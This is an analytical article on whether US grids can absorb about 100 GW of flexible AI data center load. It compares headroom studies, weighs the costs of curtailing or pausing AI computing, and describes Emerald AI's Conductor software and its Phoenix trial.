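AEMA's first premise is that the grid has room for more demand in all but a small number of hours. Sivaram says it has room for 100 GW, provided data centers are "just moderately flexible" in the worst hours of the year. He cites no source, but the figure almost certainly comes from *Rethinking Load Growth*, the February 2025 Duke study that Tyler Norris led before he joined Google. The nearest of the study's several totals is 98 GW. News outlets rounded up from the day the study was published, when Latitude Media ran *The US grid may have over 100 GW of load to spare*.

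### How the Duke study counts headroom

The Duke study covers 22 balancing authorities, which keep supply and demand equal within their areas from moment to moment. They are the seven regional grid operators, eight power systems in the Southeast and seven in the West, and together they serve 95 percent of peak demand in the continental US. Norris and his three co-authors took each area's hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 and used the highest summer hour and the highest winter hour as thresholds, reasoning that planners must have provided for at least that much demand. The summer threshold also applies in April, May, September and October, and the winter one in March and November.

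The authors then add the same amount of new load to every hour of the nine years. Whenever the total passes the threshold, the new load has to give up the excess:

- excess in an hour = existing demand + new load − seasonal threshold (or zero, if the result is negative)
- curtailment rate = the year's total excess ÷ (new load × 8,760 hours)

An area's headroom is the amount of new load at which the rate, averaged over the nine years, equals a chosen limit.

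Suppose a region has a threshold of 50 GW and gains 5 GW of constant new load, which would use 43,800 GWh a year. Total demand passes the threshold only when existing demand is above 45 GW. If that happens for 60 hours a year, and existing demand averages 47 GW in those hours, the new load must reduce its use by an average of 2 GW. The reduction totals 120 GWh, a curtailment rate of 0.27 percent. A complete shutdown for 24 hours or a 10 percent cut for 240 hours would produce the same rate.

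| Limit on the curtailment rate | National headroom | Hours a year with any cut | Hours a year with a cut of more than half | Average length of an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 12 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 22 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 43 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 204 | 4.5 hours |

The study's figures for the 22 areas do add up to the first three totals. The 0.5 percent curtailment for the 98 GW is a share of the new load's energy. Wood Mackenzie described it as a share of the year, but the new load would face some curtailment in 177 hours, or 2 percent of the year, and the average cut in those hours would be about a quarter of its demand.

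At the 0.5 percent limit, PJM has 18 GW of headroom, MISO has 15 GW, and the Texas and central plains operators have 10 GW each. Areas with short, sharp peaks tend to have more headroom relative to their size than areas with steady demand. California has only 5 GW, and 92 percent of its curtailment falls in winter, when its threshold is lower. Some of the generation built for the state's summer peak would probably be idle then, so the study may understate California's headroom.

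### What the calculation leaves out

The Duke study describes itself as a first-order assessment and says its results "cannot be taken as an accurate estimate" of the load the system could add. It also warns against concluding that the country can do without new peaking plants or a larger grid. The Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026), on a follow-up study by other Duke researchers, makes the more modest claim that flexibility could substantially reduce the new generating capacity the country needs over the next decade.

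Most seriously, the calculation omits the network and treats each balancing area as a single point, even PJM, which covers 13 states and Washington, D.C. An area's total load can stay below the threshold while a data center overloads the line that feeds it. The Duke study estimates that Texas has 10 GW of headroom, but an analysis in T&D World's *Aligning Transmission Investment with Development Realities* (2025) found that only 17 percent of the state's substations had capacity for growth. *Shift or curtail?* (2026), a modeling study of data center flexibility, also criticizes the Duke method for omitting the network. The method estimates how much flexible load fits under present peaks, but not where on the network the flexibility has to be.

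The calculation also assumes that enough power plants are running whenever demand is below its record. But plants break down, sometimes many at once in extreme cold, and solar output disappears in the evening. A grid can therefore run short when demand is well below the threshold, and data centers would face cuts in hours that the study counts as safe. The study acknowledges that the riskiest hours are moving away from the peak as wind and solar grow. It also leaves out the time plants need to start up or change their output.

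The headroom estimate is too low, according to the paper, because planners keep a reserve margin above the highest expected demand, so a system should be able to serve more than the highest demand it has served before. This is true in principle, but the reserve is there to cover breakdowns and unusual weather. If data centers used it routinely, less would be left for either.

The headroom may also shrink. The thresholds are based on past demand, and some of the plants that met it will close. Brancucci and colleagues assume about 20 GW of retirements in PJM by 2030. PJM projects that its capacity surplus will turn into a deficit of nearly 27 GW by 2035, according to the University of Chicago. Growth in demand from homes, factories and inflexible data centers also uses up this headroom.

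Flexible data centers would also have to share the headroom with each other. By the Duke study's figures, increasing new load from 98 GW to 126 GW raises total curtailment from about 4,300 GWh a year to about 11,000 GWh. If everyone shares the cuts equally, curtailment for the first 98 GW doubles because of later customers. If the last 28 GW take all the extra cuts, their own rate is nearly 3 percent. Brancucci and colleagues say both ways of dividing the cuts need more research. A developer expecting 0.5 percent would want the contract to specify how the cuts are divided.

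Finally, the study assumes that every cut happens in full. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) points out that planners often don't know in advance exactly how flexible a data center will be, which adds uncertainty to their reliability studies.

### A second national estimate

*Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, November 2026) tested AEMA's 100 GW figure with a more detailed model. Nils Johnson and Geoff Blanford work at EPRI. The model divides the country into 16 regions and simulates power plants, batteries and the lines between regions for every hour of 2024. The study kept generation and storage at 2024 levels, added between 10 and 150 GW of constant new load, and let the model place that load wherever it would need the least curtailment. The model prices curtailment at $100,000 per MWh, so it uses curtailment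 only as a last resort.

The first 10 GW of new load needed no curtailment. The model placed most of it in California, Texas and the southern Mountain states, where existing batteries could shift their output into the hour when spare capacity was lowest. Beyond 10 GW, the required curtailment grew quickly. The table gives national averages, weighted by where the model placed the load.

| New load | Curtailment rate | Hours a year with any cut | Hours with a cut of more than half | Hours with a cut above 90% | Events a year | Longest event |
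|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 GW | under 0.1% | 2 | under 1 | under 1 | 1 | 2 hours |
| 50 GW | under 0.1% | 16 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 hours |
| 100 GW | 0.5% | 146 | 26 | 3 | 33 | 13 hours |
| 150 GW | 1.5% | 459 | 82 | 8 | 72 | 26 hours |

At 100 GW, the curtailment rate is nearly the same as in the Duke study, and the number of hours with a cut of more than half is close, at 26 compared with 22. Because the two teams used very different methods, this agreement is good support for the Duke calculations. However, curtailment events last longer in the newer model, averaging five hours instead of about two.

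The main disagreement is over how to describe the result. The Duke study stresses that the new load keeps at least half its power in nearly 90 percent of the curtailed hours. Johnson and colleagues stress the worst hour, when 15 of the 16 regions must cut more than 90 percent of the new load once the country adds 100 GW. The Duke formula also requires cutting the entire new load in the hour of record demand, because existing demand already equals the threshold.

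"Moderately flexible" is misleading because a data center has to equip itself for that worst hour. The energy it gives up over a year is moderate, but for a few hours it has to draw almost nothing from the grid. Johnson and colleagues cite a 25 percent cut from a three-hour demonstration at one site. If 100 GW of data centers could each cut their draw by that much, they would still take 75 GW in the peak hour, and somebody would have to build power plants to supply it.

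To fit 100 GW under the existing peak, nearly every site would need batteries or generators for almost all of its load, or would have to shut down. Data centers commonly have diesel generators for blackouts, but air-quality rules may restrict their use for anything else.

From their model, Johnson and colleagues conclude that the usable headroom within practical limits is near 50 GW, about half of AEMA's figure. That estimate depends partly on a judgment about what a data center can tolerate. At 50 GW, the deepest cuts already exceed 90 percent in 14 of the 16 regions, so cuts at 100 GW are hardly deeper, but they are longer and more frequent, with about nine times as many curtailed hours a year. A site with four-hour batteries might cope with most events at 50 GW but would often run out at 100 GW, while a site with enough generators and fuel could manage either. The actual number of hours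 will also depend on the triggers in grid operators' rules, such as a market price.

Johnson and colleagues describe their results as upper bounds. They leave out the power lines within each region, model a single year of weather, and do not simulate sudden plant failures, all of which make the headroom look larger. But they also leave out flexible demand from other customers and assume that no region had more capacity than its reserve rules required in 2024, so any surplus counts as zero. Both choices make the headroom look smaller. They think the missing lines are probably the largest error, so the true figure is more likely to be below their estimate than above it.

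### Where developers want to build

The national totals assume that data centers are built where the grid has spare capacity. Johnson and colleagues compared these modeled locations with the ones developers have announced, using EPRI's projection of 49 GW of new data center demand between 2024 and 2030. Curtailment rates exceeded 0.1 percent in six regions with the announced locations, compared with none with the modeled locations.

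The largest mismatch is in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, where announced projects would add about 13 GW of demand, compared with less than 4 GW in the model. With no new power plants, data centers there would lose about 2 percent of their energy to curtailment, spread over more than 550 hours and 88 events. In Texas, the other region with a large share of announced projects, the rate is about 0.2 percent. Under AEMA's offer, data centers therefore seem likely to give up fairly little power in Texas and much more around Virginia, where some of the longest reported waits for grid connections are.

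These regional figures still leave out local lines. EPRI has also tested siting and flexibility on a stylized Texas grid for 2030, according to its *Thought Leadership* page, and Johnson and colleagues report that transmission bottlenecks significantly reduced headroom in that work. *EPRI's Headroom Framework* (Manjuré, 2026) defines headroom as the new load a system can take in all periods before it violates reliability requirements. Measuring it this way requires planners to examine the chance of power shortages, the limits of individual generators and network flows together. Neither national estimate does all of this.

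### Six sites in PJM

The six-site study by Brancucci and colleagues covers a much smaller area but includes the local network. They used a real utility's transmission model and its records of past power flows to simulate a full year, hour by hour, with one 500 MW data center at a time. They also checked whether the grid would stay within its limits after equipment failures.

Two of the sites had room for the full 500 MW. The data centers at the other four needed 7, 11, 13 and 35 hours of transmission curtailment a year, in three or four events each. This supports AEMA's premise for a single data center, since some lines that cannot carry 500 MW at all times can do so in all but a few hours of the year.

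The result is weaker when several data centers connect at once. In an appendix, Brancucci and colleagues put a 700 MW data center at all six sites simultaneously. Curtailment rose to as much as 166 hours a year at the worst-affected site, and the energy lost there could reach 24,628 MWh, more than ten times the highest figure in the one-at-a-time runs. Some of the increase comes from the larger data centers, but they attribute it mainly to congestion on a small number of lines. They consider it unlikely that all six would connect at the same time. But developers do cluster, and a faster connection would be most valuable to them in places that are already crowded.

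Another weakness is that the detailed network model covered only one utility and its links to its neighbors, so it would miss many effects farther away. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy Research says in Latitude Media's *A Google-backed blueprint for FERC's data center fast lane* that taking a large load or generator offline can redirect power flows across all of PJM and may require distant upgrades.

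Utilities can also find spare capacity without any flexibility from data centers. A line can carry more current when wind or cold air cools it, but utilities often set its limit from fixed assumptions about the weather. When Brancucci and colleagues applied weather-based limits at the least and most constrained of the four sites, neither needed any transmission curtailment at 500 MW. They caution that this was a simple calculation and that real lines need closer study.

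### How much time flexibility saves

The three-to-five-year saving that Brancucci and colleagues estimate applies to sites that would otherwise wait for a major upgrade. The saving is much smaller where the upgrade is minor. They say a utility can replace the wires on an existing line in as little as two to three years, and that an ordinary connection takes two, so a flexible data center might connect a year sooner or no sooner at all.

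At the two sites without a transmission limit, the whole saving depends on avoiding the wait for new power plants, partly by buying capacity from projects already in PJM's queue. The study estimates that each 500 MW data center could obtain 158 MW of capacity from off-site sources within two years. Of this, 118 MW would come from solar farms with a rated output of about 2,000 MW, because PJM counts only 6 percent of a solar farm's rated output toward meeting peak demand. If those solar farms are late, the data center has to find other capacity or wait for firm service.

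Camus Energy (2026), whose staff led the study, now uses the same range to market its software. In its slides, the company makes a general promise that utilities connect data centers "3–5 years sooner" with Camus, but the estimate comes from modeling six hypothetical data centers.

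## How far AI training and inference can cut their power use

AEMA's second premise is that AI data centers can avoid using grid power in the hours when supply is short. The worst hours require cuts of more than 90 percent, which a site can't achieve by slowing or pausing only part of its computing, so it also needs batteries or generators. The number it needs depends on how much of its computing can stop.

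### Ways to cut grid draw

| Method | Speed | Depth | Duration | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping chip power or clock speed | Seconds | Part of the chips' own power | Hours or longer | Slower output |
| Pausing jobs | Seconds to minutes | Down to idle power | As long as the job's owner accepts | Repeated work, higher demand afterwards |
| Delaying queued jobs | As running jobs finish | Depends on the queue | Hours | Later results |
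| Moving requests to another region | Seconds to minutes | Depends on spare chips elsewhere | Hours | Slower replies, more demand elsewhere |
| Cooling ahead of time | Minutes | Part of the cooling load | Short | Extra cooling before or after |
| Discharging batteries | Under a second | Up to the whole site | Minutes to about four hours | Recharging, energy losses |
| Running generators | Seconds to minutes | Up to the whole site | As long as the fuel lasts | Exhaust, noise, permit limits |

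An operator can cap a chip's power with a software command without stopping the job. But the chips account for only part of a site's draw. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) models a campus of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips that needs a power supply of about 131 MW. That is 1,310 W per chip, although each chip is rated at only 700 W. The rest covers other server parts, cooling, losses and a safety margin. Cutting the chips' power by 30 percent would therefore lower the site's draw by about 16 percent, or 19 percent if the cooling load fell in proportion.

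Pausing a training job cuts its power use further. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything else needed to resume. With a few minutes' notice, an operator can save a checkpoint before stopping; otherwise, the job has to repeat the work done since the last one. Paused chips keep drawing idle power unless the operator shuts the servers down. *Quantifying and Attributing Power Flexibility from GPU-Heavy Data Centers* (Ji, Crozier and Liska, 2026) assumes that a server with four chips draws at most 3,000 W and 900 W when idle, so a pause that leaves the server on cuts its draw by at most 70 percent.

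Moving work to another site leaves the total amount of computing unchanged. Google already shifts some of its workloads, and *AI Greenferencing* (2025) proposes routing inference among small data centers at wind farms, according to how much wind power each has. The receiving site needs idle chips and a grid that isn't also under strain. Neither is certain on the hottest day of the year, when a heat wave may cover several states.

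Data centers already have batteries in their uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), which keep servers running during a blackout until the generators start. These batteries typically last minutes, and an operator who drains them for the grid has no cover if a blackout follows. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) combines them with delayed computing, but treats backup as their primary function. Canary Media's *A new class of batteries helps data centers play nicely* describes a UPS from the startup ON.Energy that is also meant to protect the grid from disturbances the data center causes. Curtailment that lasts for hours requires much larger batteries, such as the ones Newkirk and colleagues model, which deliver 60 MW for four hours.

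Backup diesel generators can cover longer events. Gas turbines are better suited to frequent use, but Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years for new ones.

### Why output falls more slowly than power

The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. A slower clock allows a lower voltage. If the clock speed falls by 10 percent and the voltage by 5 percent, switching power falls by about 19 percent, while the chip does at most 10 percent less work.

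Many AI jobs spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory, so a faster processor would do little to speed them up. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found that a power cap on Nvidia's H200 lowers the clock speed of the processing cores but leaves the memory clock almost unchanged. Jobs limited by memory therefore lose little output under a cap.

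The five authors all work at Emerald AI. They did 131 training runs on up to 32 chips, with power caps from 200 W to the full 700 W per chip, and divided the percentage of power saved by the percentage of output lost. A ratio of 1 means that power and output fall by the same percentage. The ratios ranged from 1.10 to 2.67, so every job lost a smaller percentage of output than of power. The last column below applies each median ratio to a 25 percent power cut. The results are approximate because the ratio changes with the depth of the cap.

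| Training job | Median ratio of power saved to output lost | Output lost for a 25% cut in chip power |
|---|---|---|
| Dense models | 1.27 | about 20% |
| Mixture-of-experts models, pretraining | 1.43 | about 17% |
| Mixture-of-experts models, fine-tuning | 2.10 | about 12% |

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and fine-tuning adapts a finished model to a task. A dense model uses all its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), while a mixture-of-experts model uses only a few. Only the last group is statistically distinct from the others.

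Some jobs lose less output than others when their power is capped, so an operator can preserve output by capping those jobs more tightly. Colangelo and colleagues simulated a 30 percent power cut and set the caps using a prediction of each job's tolerance. This closed 63 percent of the gap in output between treating all jobs equally and allocating power perfectly. The study measures chip power rather than site power, and its largest model has about 70 billion parameters, so it is weaker evidence for frontier training runs on tens of thousands of chips.

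During inference, the chip first reads the prompt, which keeps its processing cores busy, and then generates the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. Each new token requires the chip to read much of the model from memory, so memory speed usually limits decoding. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) found that capping an H100's power at 400 W did not slow decoding.

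A power cap that doesn't reduce output often doesn't save power either. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured AI agents on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and found that each chip drew about 420 W while handling a single reasoning request, so caps of 600 W and 500 W had no effect. A 400 W cap saved about 5 percent, with output still at 48 tokens per second. A 300 W cap cut chip power by 29 percent, but output fell by 68 percent and the energy used per token rose 2.5-fold. A site could save the same amount of power with far less lost output by pausing some chips and leaving the others alone. This loss of efficiency depends on the load, however. With four requests arriving every second, 300 W was the most efficient setting tested.

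*The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) recommends lowering the clock speed instead of setting a power cap. Where memory was the limit, this saved up to 32 percent of the energy used in decoding and reduced output by less than 1 percent. An operator who can save that much with so little loss of output should do so all year. That would lower the site's normal draw, which helps the grid, but the operator could not offer the same saving again as a curtailment on a hot afternoon.

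### Which work can wait

**Large training runs** are technically easy to pause because one company usually owns the whole run, no user is waiting for an answer, and the software already saves checkpoints. With 50 hours of curtailment a year, a three-month run would lose about 12 hours if the curtailment were spread evenly, or about two days if it all fell during the run.

The thousands of chips in a training run work in step and exchange results after every round, so the slowest chip sets the pace for all of them. Capping the power of a tenth of the chips can slow the entire run while saving very little power, so the cap has to apply to every chip. Stopping the run also removes a very large load from the grid at once, which can disturb the grid unless the site ramps down gradually. Newkirk and colleagues note that even in normal operation, a single server's power draw can change by thousands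 of watts within milliseconds, with all the servers changing together.

Fine-tuning runs and experiments are smaller jobs, often on a few servers each, so a scheduler can stop some of them without affecting the rest. In Emerald AI's measurements, fine-tuning of mixture-of-experts models also lost the least performance under power caps. The main drawback is that researchers wait longer for results. For a lab racing its competitors, that delay matters more than the value of the lost chip time.

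**Batch inference**, such as classifying a million documents overnight or generating text for training another model, is the easiest work to interrupt because the operator can stop between requests and lose almost nothing. But it may not be able to wait until a curtailment ends. *Characterisation and Quantification of Data Centre Flexibility for Power System Support* (2025) assumes that only 15 percent of flexible work can wait as long as three hours, and that most of it can wait no more than one. In the national model by Johnson and colleagues, the average curtailment at 100 GW lasts five hours.

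Live chat users notice a delay of seconds, so the operator cannot postpone the work until the evening. It can reduce a data center's power use by sending new requests to another region, answering with a smaller model, or accepting slower replies. Chat servers still draw a good deal of power when they have few requests, so power use falls much less than the number of requests.

**Long-running agents** may work for hours on a task such as writing and testing a program, and a user who expects the result tomorrow will hardly notice a 20-minute pause. But a website or another company's software that the agent is using may time out during the pause, and the server has to save or rebuild the working context held in the chip's memory. Agent requests may also run on the same servers as live chat, so the operator needs to know which requests are urgent. Customers have little reason to mark their requests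 as non-urgent unless they pay less for them.

Inference has grown quickly in 2026. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that use of AI has surged as token prices have fallen. More chat makes it harder to reduce a data center's power use by limiting its computing, because users are waiting for replies and because a power cap saves less during decoding. Agents could offset some of this if companies sell them with flexible deadlines. No study has yet measured how much agent work could wait.

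### What a large fleet could give up

Most research on this question is a poor guide to AI. *To Defer or To Shift?* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly examined scientific computing on clusters of ordinary processors and largely ignored the response times that AI services promise. The 2025 study that limits most delays to an hour also cites estimates, based on a Google classification of workloads and an older record of jobs at the Chinese company Alibaba, that up to 70 percent of data center work is flexible.

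*Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) reports a much lower figure from a newer Alibaba record. The record covers 185 days of training, live and batch inference, and development on 155,410 AI chips in 17 clusters. Without meter readings, Meiyi Li of Louisiana State University estimated power from each chip's type, task and activity. By this estimate, the fleet drew about 56 MW on average, including cooling.

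Li counts a job as available for immediate curtailment if Alibaba had marked it as low priority, since the company already reserves the right to interrupt such jobs. These jobs used 6 MW, but the chips would still draw 2.4 MW while idle, so pausing the jobs would save 3.6 MW, or 6.35 percent of the fleet's draw. Emerald AI's trial in Phoenix, described in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025), cut power use by 25 percent.

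Grid planners need to know how much will be available when they call for it, which is less than the average:

| Length of the cut | Available 95% of the time | Share of the fleet's average draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.51 MW | 4.5% |
| 4 hours | 2.32 MW | 4.2% |
| 24 hours | 1.95 MW | 3.5% |

These figures assume that every low-priority job stops on command and that nothing takes its place. If only half of the promised power could be cut, each figure would halve. The table also covers a portfolio of 13 clusters. For a four-hour cut, a developer could promise 38 percent of a single cluster's average flexible power, compared with 66 percent for the 13 together. Pooling helped less than it would have if the clusters were independent, because their busy periods tended to coincide. A developer who signs an agreement for one campus therefore can't assume that it will cut power as reliably as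 a whole fleet.

Delaying jobs that had not yet started cut power use by only 0.008 MW. Alibaba's scheduler kept the chips close to fully allocated and started urgent jobs quickly, so there was rarely a queue of training or batch work to delay.

Li's total probably understates how much such a fleet could cut. It leaves out power caps on the jobs that keep running, as well as high-priority training and batch inference, which took a third of the power used for computing jobs. If pausing the high-priority work saved the same proportion of its power, the total cut would be about 17 percent of the fleet's draw. Shutting down the paused chips completely would raise it to about 28 percent. Alibaba also set these priorities when no grid connection depended on them. A developer who could open years earlier by interrupting more work would presumably mark more of it as interruptible. But even 28 percent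 is far below the 90 percent cuts in the worst hours.

Pausing jobs also shifts their power demand to a later hour. If each job paused during the fleet's four-hour cut loses the half hour of work done since its last checkpoint, Li calculates that the fleet needs 12.5 percent more energy to catch up than it saved. If the other jobs' power rises by a tenth during the catch-up, the catch-up takes about four and a half hours, and a second cut in that period could remove less power.

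### The cost of an idle chip

Newkirk and colleagues' figures imply that one MWh powers an H100 and its share of the site for about 763 hours. The revenue a site gives up for each MWh it cuts therefore depends on the hourly rent of a chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an index of actual transactions and a higher median advertised rate for mid-October 2026. The cloud company Nebius charges even more for on-demand use, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

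| Price of an H100 per hour | Revenue per MWh used | Revenue lost per MWh cut, if paused chips keep drawing 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $2.74 (transactions) | $2,100 | $3,000 |
| $3.53 (advertised median) | $2,700 | $3,800 |
| $4.50 (Nebius, on demand) | $3,400 | $4,900 |

Capping power can be cheaper. At the transaction price, and if cooling power falls in proportion, each MWh saved this way costs about $2,600 in lost output for training a dense model and about $1,600 for fine-tuning a mixture-of-experts model.

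Wholesale power normally costs tens of dollars per MWh. At $50, electricity for an H100 costs less than 7 cents an hour, so pausing the chip would pay for itself only in a severe shortage, when prices can reach thousands of dollars. *AI Greenferencing* argues that losing a few hours of chip time is worthwhile if power is much cheaper throughout the chip's life. But at current chip rents, even free power would make up for losing only about 2 percent of the chip's hours.

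Ji and colleagues reach similar prices by simulating five days of queued jobs on 400 chips. Shifting the cooling starts to pay at about $30 per MWh, and moving small jobs that fill gaps in the schedule starts to pay at prices between $30 and $300. Delaying or reordering the other jobs starts to pay at $600, but most of that flexibility costs more than $3,000. Their model also weighs power prices against revenue per chip-hour, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. An operator can still offer a small cut at a modest price, but the price rises steeply for larger cuts.

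These estimates could be too high, because work postponed to a quiet night is not lost if the site has spare chips then. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports signs that some developers rented more chips than they can use. The estimates could also be too low. Training runs draw less than the full design load, so each MWh supports more chip-hours than the table assumes. Newer chips may also earn more from the same power. Nebius charges 1.9 times as much for a B200 as for an H100, so pausing a B200 loses more revenue per MWh unless it uses at least 1.9 times the power.

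The calculation changes when the reward is an earlier connection. Rented at $2.74 an hour each, one megawatt of H100s earns about $18 million a year, more than twice the $8 million that Brancucci and colleagues assume. Fifty hours of full cuts a year would cost about $150,000 per megawatt. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of connecting earlier, because a developer who has to wait can put off buying chips, while one who accepts curtailment has already paid for the chips that stand idle. But even if only a tenth of the rent were profit, a year's head start would be worth $1.8 million per megawatt, enough to cover 12 years of such curtailment.

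### Batteries or paused computing

A developer who accepts curtailment has to choose how to reduce its draw from the grid. Emerald AI argues for reducing the computing itself, because software can make many of the cuts without new equipment and output falls by less than power use. Computing can also be paused with no fixed time limit, while a four-hour battery runs out after four hours. Pausing produces no exhaust, although a job that has to repeat work uses more energy in total.

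The opposing view is that chips are too valuable to stop, so operators will promise flexibility and deliver it with batteries and generators while the computing runs as usual. The cost of an idle chip supports this view only if data centers must cut their power use often. Greenbaum (2026), in *Nvidia And Google Form AI Energy Management Alliance*, doubts that developers will invest in flexible data centers if the savings are smaller than promised.

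Suppose a site needs a four-hour battery for each megawatt it has to cut, and the alternative is to pause computing worth $3,000 per MWh. With 50 hours of full cuts a year, the battery saves $150,000 a year. Using the 13-year battery life and 7 percent discount rate that Newkirk and colleagues assume, those savings are worth about $1.25 million today. The battery therefore pays for itself if buying and running it costs less than about $310 per kilowatt-hour of storage, which is probably achievable. With 16 hours of cuts a year, the average in the national model for 50 GW of new load, the break-even cost falls to about $100, which batteries probably can't meet. Batteries can also earn money in other ways, such as charging when power is cheap, so the true break-even costs are somewhat higher.

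The most likely design combines these methods, as in the earlier example of the 500 MW campus. Batteries cover the common short events, and some capping and pausing makes the batteries last longer. When a rare event outlasts the batteries, the operator either stops most of the computing or starts the generators.

This last choice matters most to the neighbors. Diesel generators covering all of the campus's cuts would supply only about 0.2 percent of its energy, so they would add little carbon. But they would release exhaust near people's homes, often on hot afternoons when smog is already bad. Batteries and paused computing avoid this local exhaust, although batteries waste some of the energy they store, and their emissions depend on the power plants that charge them.

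Gas plants that run for much of the year are a larger problem. Rives (2026), in *Air pollution from data center power projects is a rising concern*, reports opposition to a gas project for data centers in rural Ohio and a challenge to the air permit of a 4.4 GW plant in Pennsylvania. A developer who buys such a plant to get through curtailments also has a reason to run it whenever its power is cheaper than the grid's. Burnand and Hitchcock (2026), in *The Storage Solution*, argue for batteries based on reliability, cost and emissions, and Canary Media's *Why batteries, not gas plants, should be data centers' first choice* reaches the same conclusion based on their report.

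Developers who buy that many batteries may consider going off-grid. Newkirk and colleagues compared the cost of a grid connection with that of off-grid gas and off-grid solar with batteries, including the computing lost while each was being built. Solar and batteries, wired together with direct current, were the cheapest option in 85 percent of US locations, or 55 percent if gas plants could be built faster. They were rarely the cheapest when the lost computing was excluded. Their advantage depends on long waits for the grid, so the faster connections AEMA proposes would make going off-grid less attractive.

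## Emerald AI and its demonstrations

Sivaram's evidence that AI data centers can adjust their power use consists of Google's agreements with utilities and, by his count, six trials that his own company ran with Nvidia. Company documents identify five trials, on clusters of 80 to 256 chips, and only three have detailed published results.

### Founding and funding

Sivaram founded Emerald AI in Washington, D.C., in November 2024. He is a physicist who had worked for the wind power developer Ørsted and for John Kerry, President Biden's climate envoy. He started the company after concluding that new power plants could not keep up with AI, according to *Emerald AI and Nvidia aim to offer the fast pass* (Blum, 2026). The company stayed out of public view until 1 July 2025, when it announced its first funding round and the results of a trial in Phoenix.

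| Round | Amount | Lead investors | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, announced July 2025 | $24.5 million | Radical Ventures | None |
| Extension, October 2025 | $18 million | Radical Ventures, Lowercarbon Capital | None |
| Strategic round, March 2026 | $25 million | Energy Impact Partners | About $250 million |
| Series A, August 2026 | $150 million | Energize Capital, DCVC | $1.05 billion |

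The total is about $217 million. *Nvidia-backed Emerald AI raising $25M to cut data center energy demand* (Axios) cites two unnamed people for the March valuation, while *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down* (Dina, 2026) attributes the August figure to the company. If both figures are right, Emerald AI's value roughly quadrupled in five months.

Nvidia invested in Emerald AI's seed round and in both 2026 rounds. Two other AEMA members own stakes. National Grid invested through its venture arm, and Mercom India's *Emerald AI Raises $150 Million Series A Funding at $1.05 Billion Valuation* lists RWE among the August investors. Siemens, Samsung, the turbine maker GE Vernova, and In-Q-Tel, the venture fund of the US intelligence agencies, also own stakes. Google is not on the published investor lists, but its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, invested personally in the seed round. Axios'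 *Nvidia stakes new startup that flips script on data center power* also names Tyler Norris as an adviser to Emerald AI in July 2025, five months after his Duke study appeared.

It is less clear how Emerald AI earns money, and no figures for its revenue or prices turned up. Its clearest commercial role is in Santa Clara, California, where it administers flexibility for large data centers in Silicon Valley Power's program, according to its own account in a World Economic Forum report (2026). Data center operators are the other likely source of income, probably through fees for running Conductor. SiliconANGLE's *Data center power startup Emerald AI raises $150M at $1.05B valuation* (2026) reports that the company plans to spend the August funding on more commercial deployments.

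### How Conductor works

Emerald Conductor connects the utility's control room to the software that schedules jobs on a cluster. The utility sends a signal specifying how much to reduce power, when to start and for how long, and how quickly power must fall and rise again. For example, the utility might ask for 30 percent less power for two hours, starting in ten minutes.

Conductor needs information on which jobs can slow down. In Phoenix, Emerald AI gave every job one of four tags. A Flex 0 job could not lose any output. Jobs tagged Flex 1, 2 and 3 could lose up to 10, 25 and 50 percent of their average output over three to six hours. In London, Conductor took job priorities from the cluster's existing scheduler.

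A simulator predicts how much power each possible action would save and how much it would slow each job. Conductor can cap the power of a job's chips, pause the job or give it fewer chips. It can also send requests to a second site if the company has one. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, the Phoenix paper, compares two rules for choosing which jobs to slow. The "greedy" rule starts with the most flexible jobs, so it disturbs as few jobs as possible. The "fair" rule spreads the slowdown over all the jobs in proportion to their tags. Combining power caps and pauses under the fair rule gave the best compromise between total output and the number of disturbed jobs.

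During the cut, Conductor compares the cluster's power with the target and adjusts the jobs again if the power drifts from it. The chips report their own power every second or so, but a utility bills and plans for everything behind the meter. For the London trial, Emerald AI therefore built a model that uses the chips' readings to estimate the power of a whole rack, including ordinary processors, storage and network equipment. The model also learned how different kinds of job respond to caps and pauses, so Conductor could predict an action's effect before taking it.

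If customers mark every job as urgent, Conductor has nothing to slow down. The Phoenix team accepts that cloud companies will have to offer customers lower prices or better access to chips in return for flexible deadlines.

Conductor can also control batteries and generators, but the Phoenix and London results come from computing alone.

### The Phoenix trial

The first trial took place in May 2025 on 256 Nvidia A100 chips in an Oracle data center. It was part of DCFlex, EPRI's program of data center flexibility trials. Two local utilities, Salt River Project and Arizona Public Service, set the requirements. The cluster had to reduce its power over 15 minutes to 25 percent below its average base load, hold that level for three hours, and ramp back up over another 15 minutes. Afterwards, it had to stay below its level before the cut, so that paused jobs would not cause a new peak when they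 resumed.

Conductor met these requirements on 1 May, during Arizona Public Service's peak, and again on 3 May, during Salt River Project's. In a replay of a 2020 emergency in California, the cluster cut its power use by 15 percent and then by a further 10 percent. In all, the team ran 33 experiments of three to six hours with 212 jobs, and reports that no job lost more output than its tag allowed.

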